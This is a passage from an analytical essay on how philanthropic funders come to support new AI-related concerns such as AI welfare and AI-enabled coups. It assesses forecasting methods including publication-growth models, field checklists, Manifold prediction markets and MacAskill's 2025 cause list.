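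Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) makes the broader criticism that the theory lists circumstances that make success more or less likely, but gives little detail on how particular institutions and networks bring it about. Any table of tipping events has the same weakness. For example, the entry "Champion, 2015" gives a date but does not explain why Karnofsky changed his mind, which would be more useful to know.

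In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that new ideas win because their supporters build networks and organise, and he rejected the view that the best ones win by themselves. He also warned that single case studies do not produce general knowledge, and he wanted to know whether intellectual movements come in waves, as political protests do, with early movements making later ones easier.

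Something like this has happened with AI. Cooperative AI, AI welfare and the concern about coups all drew on donors, forums and researchers that the older worry about losing control had helped bring together. The comparison is therefore weaker than it would be with seven independent fields, because several of the seven funded fields owe their success partly to the same support. That support also gives later concerns an advantage that nanotechnology did not have in 1986.

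### Savoie's advice to newcomers

Joey Savoie, who co-founded the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, published practical advice in 2018 for people who wanted effective altruists to adopt a new cause. Savoie recommended putting in serious time, choosing one specific intervention, and comparing it numerically with the most similar cause that effective altruists already supported. Savoie also advised advocates to begin with a summary, ask readers to change only one belief at a time, and treat both causes with equal rigour. To illustrate the need for equal rigour, Savoie cited bus advertisements that claimed to save a life for $1. Savoie still gave to charities that claimed to do it for $3,000, because the two figures came from completely different methods.

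The advice to be specific fits the record well, since Forethought's concrete safeguards probably helped its concern rank above gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours also made the kind of comparison Savoie wanted. It suggested that work on power grabs might be even more important for people to consider than work on AI takeover, because so few people were working on power grabs.

Cooperative AI gained support more easily because people could change one belief at a time. Researchers and later funders could support the work without sharing its first donor's fear of extreme suffering. AI welfare is harder to separate from its difficult premise, because anyone who pays to protect AI systems from suffering has to accept that those systems might be able to suffer.

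The numerical comparison was not necessary for funding. None of the landmark texts in the table won funding for its concern by showing that a dollar would do more good there than in a rival cause. Karnofsky used probabilities to describe the stakes, not to estimate what a grant would achieve. Foundations may have compared causes this way in private.

Savoie was writing for a community and reasonably assumed that a cause could do well by convincing even a small percentage of it. Most of the large early grants for these concerns depended on far fewer people. Someone trying to persuade thousands of small donors needs a calculation they can all check, while a grantmaker who has followed the subject for years may only want to know who would do the work.

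## Can the next funded concern be predicted?

If a few grantmakers decide which concerns get money, a student choosing a thesis topic or a donor looking for a neglected problem would like to know what will convince those grantmakers next. Past cases alone can't answer this, because an explanation that fits every past success may not help predict the next one. People have tried to forecast the growth of new fields by counting papers, scoring fields against a checklist, running prediction markets and asking experts. Counting papers has the best test results, but it forecasts the number of future papers, and funding for AI concerns has sometimes come before the papers.

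### Counting papers

From 2011 to 2017 IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, funded work on using papers and patents to spot new technologies early. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) addressed the same problem on a scale nobody had tried before. Murdick later ran CSET, the Washington think tank.

They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities. Each community consists of papers that cite one another and usually deal with one narrow problem. A community counted as growing exceptionally if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year over the following three years. Since the total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, the community's output had to grow by roughly 10% a year.

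To pick the likeliest candidates, they gave every community a score:

score = 0.292*S* + 0.473*V* + 0.100*C* + 0.113*J*

*S* is high if the community's share of papers is at its peak now, and *V* is high if most of its papers are recent. *C* rises when authors start citing newer work than they used to, and *J* reflects the number of papers in 250 top journals. *S* and *V* have most of the weight, so the formula mainly predicts that young, growing communities will keep growing.

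Klavans and colleagues judged the forecasts by the critical success index (CSI), which meteorologists use:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The critical success index (CSI) is TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead do well if one warning in three is right and they catch half of the storms. For each hit, they then have two false alarms and one miss, so their CSI is 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25%. This also became the target for research forecasts. The formula leaves out communities that forecasters correctly predicted would not grow exceptionally. If it included them, anyone could score about 95% in computing by never forecasting exceptional growth, because only about 5% of communities there achieve it.

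The method met the target in six of nine broad fields. In computing, forecasts from 2014 data identified 64.5% of the communities that grew exceptionally, and 42.9% of the predictions of exceptional growth were right. That gives a critical success index (CSI) of about 35%, compared with about 3% for picking the same number of communities at random. Klavans and colleagues fitted the weights partly to results from the same year, which probably raised the score a little.

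They did much worse in a field they called civics, which includes political science, law, economics and management, with a CSI of only about 13%. They suspected that news media and the internet would give earlier signs of growth in this field. Research on how to stop an AI-enabled coup would fall at least partly in it.

### Too few papers, too many years

The method works only for communities with at least 20 papers in the year of the forecast. In a smaller community, a couple of extra papers can count as exceptional growth. Going from five papers to seven in three years would qualify. When Klavans and colleagues included the small communities, the CSI stayed below 25% in every year.

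This minimum excludes most fringe concerns, which by definition only a few people write about. Going by the keyword counts above, interpretability and preference training probably met it by 2021. But when 80,000 Hours listed AI-enabled coups as a problem, the case for worrying about them rested largely on one report.

These forecasts also work best over a limited range of years. Papers take so long to write and publish that much of next year's output is already under way, so there is little left to forecast less than two years ahead. Beyond five years, researchers have moved between problems so much that the community in the forecast may no longer exist in the same form. Klavans and colleagues considered three to four years the best range, which is shorter than a student starting a doctorate would want.

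CSET tried the method on AI. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) identified 600 large clusters of AI research and forecast extreme growth for 161 of them between May 2020 and May 2023. That is more than one in four, which is too many to help a donor decide where to put money.

Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts made from 2018 data, including few-shot learning and hate-speech detection, and said they looked forward to scoring them once they had the papers for 2021. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for those scores but found none. Gracia also found no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics.

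### Newer tests

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, did publish such a test. They used 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences and flagged a topic if it met four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
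- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds with data up to 2021, flagged topics as of 2022 and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025. Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 had at least tripled. Another 11 did so without being flagged. The CSI is therefore 19/(19 + 52 + 11), or about 23%, just short of the standard for storms. Flagging 71 topics at random would have scored about 10%.

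Even 23% is probably too high, because Khanbayov and Kurban derived their four conditions from famous successes, including large language models and diffusion models, which boomed during the test years.

Interpretability, which grew more than fourfold, was one of the 11 misses because the word had been around too long to count as new. "Mechanistic interpretability", a newer name for part of the same subject, was flagged in the 2025 data after going from 27 papers to 100 in a year. By then the field had already received more than $10 million in grants, so a donor who waited for the flag would have been late. A forecast that depends on researchers adopting a new name will miss concerns that keep an old one.

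Funding also came before the boom in papers in much of biomedicine. Gracia studied 63 topics that a detection program had picked out and whose number of papers later at least tripled. The US National Institutes of Health had named 56 of them in its grants before the program listed them, typically almost five years earlier. This complicates forecasting grants from papers, because the grants may be part of the reason the papers appear.

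Gracia's figures give little evidence that the funders themselves were good at spotting growth. For each of eight funders in Europe and the United States, Gracia took up to 20 topics a year, choosing those named in the most grants from that funder. Between 21% and 36% of these topics later at least tripled, compared with about 22% expected from picking at random among the same candidates. The comparison may be unfair to funders, who have aims other than making a literature grow. Gracia also matched topics by their exact names, which missed grants that used other words. Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells the program's lists.

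Language models might eventually forecast better, because they can read papers' arguments as well as count the papers. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues gave models the literature on 52 topics up to a cut-off date and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Across 624 such tests, small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, and so easier to fulfil. All these models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems could do. *PreScience* (2026) includes a task closer to a funder's needs, predicting how much each topic's share of papers will change.

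### Scoring fields against a checklist

A checklist can cover things that citation records leave out, such as a prototype or a rich supporter. Ben Snodin, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields, each trying to develop a technology, from fusion power to lab-grown meat. For every year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded which of 29 factors were present in each field. They also judged when, if ever, the field became self-sustaining.

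Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the fastest and lab-grown meat the slowest. The other two, molecular nanotechnology and a programme to reverse ageing, had not done so after more than 30 years.

A field with fewer than 13 of the factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, and one with more than 20 was potentially quite likely to. Snodin offers these thresholds tentatively, and would be less hopeful about a field that had had many of the factors for a long time without becoming self-sustaining.

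Most of the eight fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, international competition or much public awareness. Quantum computing had the physicist Richard Feynman's support in the 1980s, but it remained a niche subject until 1994, when Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm with obvious uses in codebreaking. Within two years, the US government was inviting research proposals.

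This finding fits the AI cases better than it first appears to, because a champion controls a budget and may be unknown to the public, while a prestigious advocate may have no money to give. Snodin and Kinniment counted powerful people who want the technology to exist as a separate factor, and these people are closer to champions. In six of the eight fields, they first appeared between the earliest work and the year the field became self-sustaining.

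All eight fields that became self-sustaining had first received about $2 million a year or more from funders who tolerated failure. The two unsuccessful fields had also received such funding for a decade or longer, so steady grants are not enough. Those two were the only fields without an early prototype and the only ones that mainstream scientists were still resisting.

### How far to trust the 29 factors

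Each field got only about 10 to 20 hours of research, less if Snodin or Kinniment already knew it well. The same person recorded a field's factors and chose the year it became self-sustaining. Someone who sees several factors appear in 1996 may be inclined to choose 1996, which would make the factors look more predictive than they are. Snodin checked for this and found that the factors matched the chosen years suspiciously well compared with the years on either side. A real breakthrough could produce the same pattern, so the check was inconclusive.

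Snodin and a co-author often marked a factor as absent when they found no evidence of it, which favours fields with well-documented histories. At least three factors, including the availability of researchers, are almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field. Failures were also hard to find, and Snodin thinks the two in the sample reflect the authors' contact with effective altruists and futurists, whose favourite technologies may be unusually ambitious. Snodin suggested testing a forecasting model on new fields, but neither author planned to continue the project.

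The checklist would need a lot of rewriting before anyone could use it for concerns about AI. A battery needs a prototype and better manufacturing methods, but people worried about AI welfare are not trying to build anything. A field can also receive large grants long before it is self-sustaining. AI welfare, for example, has very likely passed $10 million in funding but still depends on a few donors. The median of 18 years is a good reason not to expect a field to be self-sustaining soon after its first big grant, but it doesn't help much in forecasting that grant.

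### Betting on new causes

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. The price of a "yes" bet works as a rough probability. If it is 69%, a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying "yes".

*Wild animal welfare?* (Wagner, 2024) announced 20 Manifold prediction markets about possible new causes for effective altruists. In 18 of them, traders bet on whether effective altruist funders will give a cause at least $10 million between late 2023 and the start of 2030. Wagner chose $10 million because a cause that receives that much should have moved beyond exploratory research and into building organisations.

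Archived copies of nine of the markets give these prices:

| Cause | Chance of $10M | Traders | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-movement campaigns for AI regulation | 71% | 14 | April 2025 |
| Wild-animal welfare | 71% | 8 | July 2025 |
| Digital sentience and consciousness | 69% | 21 | May 2026 |
| Bunkers to preserve civilisation | 65% | 7 | September 2025 |
| Preventing s-risks | 60% | 6 | October 2025 |
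| Preventing stable totalitarianism | 54% | 7 | July 2025 |
| Cryonics and brain emulation | 36% | 13 | August 2025 |
| Charter cities and similar projects | 27% | 10 | March 2026 |
| Space governance and colonisation | 13% | 8 | November 2025 |

Prices set by so few people can move a lot on very little betting. The bunker market stood at 80% in May 2025, according to an earlier copy from Manifold. By September it had fallen to 65%, although only one more trader had joined and only 50 more units of play money had been bet.

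The market on digital sentience has the most traders of the nine, and it barely reacts to news. According to Manifold, it was at 67% in April 2025 and 69% thirteen months later. In between, Longview ran the first large funding call for the subject, which should have raised the probability by more than two points if traders were paying attention.

A companion market, Manifold's *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, had 26 traders in September 2025. They gave preventing s-risks a 34% chance of being in the top three and digital sentience 19%. But digital sentience had the higher probability in the separate markets on reaching $10 million. Both sets of estimates could be right if s-risk funding is likely to be either very large or very small, but more probably few people compared them.

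### Checking the grants so far

Wagner will add up the digital sentience grants that funders have made public since October 2023. The largest known grant is New York University's $6 million endowment, but most of that came from the Navigation Fund, which Wagner does not name among the funders that count. Longview counts, but its fund's reports are private. The total that clearly qualifies may therefore still be only a few million dollars.

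The rules could also produce a "yes" for reasons that have little to do with AI. They allow neuroscience as well as philosophy, so the Astera Institute's huge brain research programme could count. Astera's money, like the Navigation Fund's, comes from Jed McCaleb. If Wagner decides that McCaleb's organisations are effective altruist funders, the market will probably resolve "yes" easily. If not, the result may depend on whether Longview publishes its grants. With three years left and several ways to reach the total, 69% seems about right, but much of the uncertainty is about which grants will be counted.

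The market on stable totalitarianism counts only projects that are mainly about that risk. 80,000 Hours has since dropped the term, so it is unclear whether a grant to detect secret loyalties in AI models would qualify. None of the 20 markets names AI-enabled coups or covers gradual disempowerment, although both became prominent within about a year of Wagner's announcement. Forecasters can bet only on concerns that someone has already written a question about. Nobody will know until 2030 how accurate these prices were.

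### An expert's list

Experts can name concerns too new to have a market. In October 2025 William MacAskill of Forethought published a list of causes for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) takes the movement's five usual areas, such as global health and AI safety, and adds eleven more:

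- the character of AI systems
- AI welfare
- economic and political rights for AI systems
- AI-driven persuasion and damage to public knowledge
- AI that improves reasoning and coordination
- coups by people using AI
- the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment
- space governance
- s-risks
- research on overall strategy.

MacAskill describes the list as illustrative and does not rank its eleven entries or give dates or amounts. With that many entries, some are almost certain to get money. Longview's 2026 calls on AI welfare and on power concentration are better evidence that MacAskill knew the field well than that he foresaw where it would go. Longview had already run its first AI welfare call when the list came out, and the report and career profile on coups were six months old by then.

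MacAskill's list would be more impressive as a prediction if a subject like space governance later received funding. A month after MacAskill published it, Manifold traders put the chance of that at only 13%. Forethought works on space governance, coups and the character of AI models, so MacAskill is recommending some of his own organisation's subjects.

MacAskill thought most of these areas could not yet absorb many people or much money because they had few organisations and fellowships, which reminded him of AI takeover risk around 2014. The comparison is a poor basis for a timetable because it is a single precedent, MacAskill was describing a shortage of places to work, and AI takeover risk had a future champion in Karnofsky. If the timing did repeat, the first $10 million would come soon after the list, and a grant on the scale of OpenAI's $30 million would come in about 2028.

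Gracia's rules for judging forecasts suggest how to test an expert properly. The forecaster has to fix the date, the full set of candidates and the definition of success in advance, and compare the result with random choice. Suppose an expert picks three of MacAskill's eleven new areas, and four of the eleven turn out to be funded. The chance of getting all three right by luck is:

4/11 × 3/10 × 2/9 ≈ 2.4%

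Three correct picks would therefore be good evidence of skill, while one would be about what luck provides.

### Forecasting a few people's decisions

One objection to all these methods is that a few funders make most of the decisions. Papers and checklists describe a field, but grants depend on what funders such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, and a few dozen grantmakers, believe. Nobody could have predicted from trends in the literature that Good Ventures would refuse to fund work on digital minds in 2024 and be open to it again by the end of 2025.

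One reply is that a few people should be easier to predict than a crowd, especially when they write so much. Karnofsky, for example, wrote about possibly making AI risk a priority nine months before Open Philanthropy made it one. Longview's staff publish long descriptions of what they want to fund. Someone who reads these posts and the funders' job ads can probably forecast better than someone who counts papers.

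This kind of prediction works over months but much less well over years. Coefficient made its grants to Tsimerman's institute and to Resolution within about six weeks of the first conversation with each, so even the grantmakers probably could not have named either grant six months earlier.

Concentration also makes each mistake matter more. Suppose three funders each have a 20% chance of taking up a concern within three years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three follow the same adviser, the chance is only 20%, and the outcome depends on one person's judgement. Someone who knows the adviser can then forecast very well, but everyone else is worse off than before. The reply is right that concentration makes prediction easier, but mostly for insiders, who may also be asking for the money.

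### Forecasts that change the outcome

Funders also read forecasts. Wagner hoped that a high price for a cause with little current work would encourage people to start projects in it, which would give funders more to support and help make the price correct. MacAskill's list began as a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the effective altruism movement, so some people who could act on it saw it before the public did.

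A forecast can also prevent the funding it predicts. If a funder who looks for neglected problems believes a confident prediction that a concern will soon be well funded, they may spend their money elsewhere.

Sealing the forecast avoids both effects. Gracia publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list, and keeps the list secret until it is judged. This is meant to stop forecasters from rewriting their predictions, but it also prevents funders from reacting to them. Gracia has sealed six lists of biomedical topics this way, to be judged in 2029 and 2030. However, a sealed list can't help a student who has to choose a subject now.

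### A target that keeps getting easier

Musk's $10 million in 2015 was probably more than all earlier spending on the risk of losing control of AI. The same sum was about 1.75% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and is about 0.54% of what they expect to give in 2026. With this expected 3.2-fold growth, a concern would need roughly $32 million in 2026 to get the share that $10 million represented in 2025. TNW reports that Coefficient gave more than that, $36.6 million, to a single organization in an established field, Redwood Research, in November 2025.

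Much more money may follow. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW reports that the figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and assumed they would give away 10% a year. Most of the money would go to causes other than AI, and a fall in AI share prices would reduce the total. Still, $10 million is 0.025% of $40 billion.

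Wagner conceded in 2024 that $10 million was "a pretty easy bar" for some causes, and considered adding markets at $50 million or $100 million. Funding has grown since then, which makes the easy bar a bigger problem because forecasters can look skilled when they are not. Suppose someone names five concerns and four of them reach the target. That is a very good result if only two in ten comparable concerns reach it, but if eight in ten do, random picks would do as well on average.

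A better target would be a second dedicated funding round and a funder whose money comes from a separate source. Rising budgets make this easier too, but it requires convincing two sets of people and keeping at least one of them convinced. Of the concerns covered here, AI-enabled coups are the most likely to reach that target next. The subject has a detailed agenda, and Longview has already completed one call for proposals on it. A second round by the end of 2028 seems more likely than not, given how fast Longview's budget is growing. Support from a government or a large foundation outside effective altruism is harder to forecast, since officials may be reluctant to pay for research on how officials could seize power.
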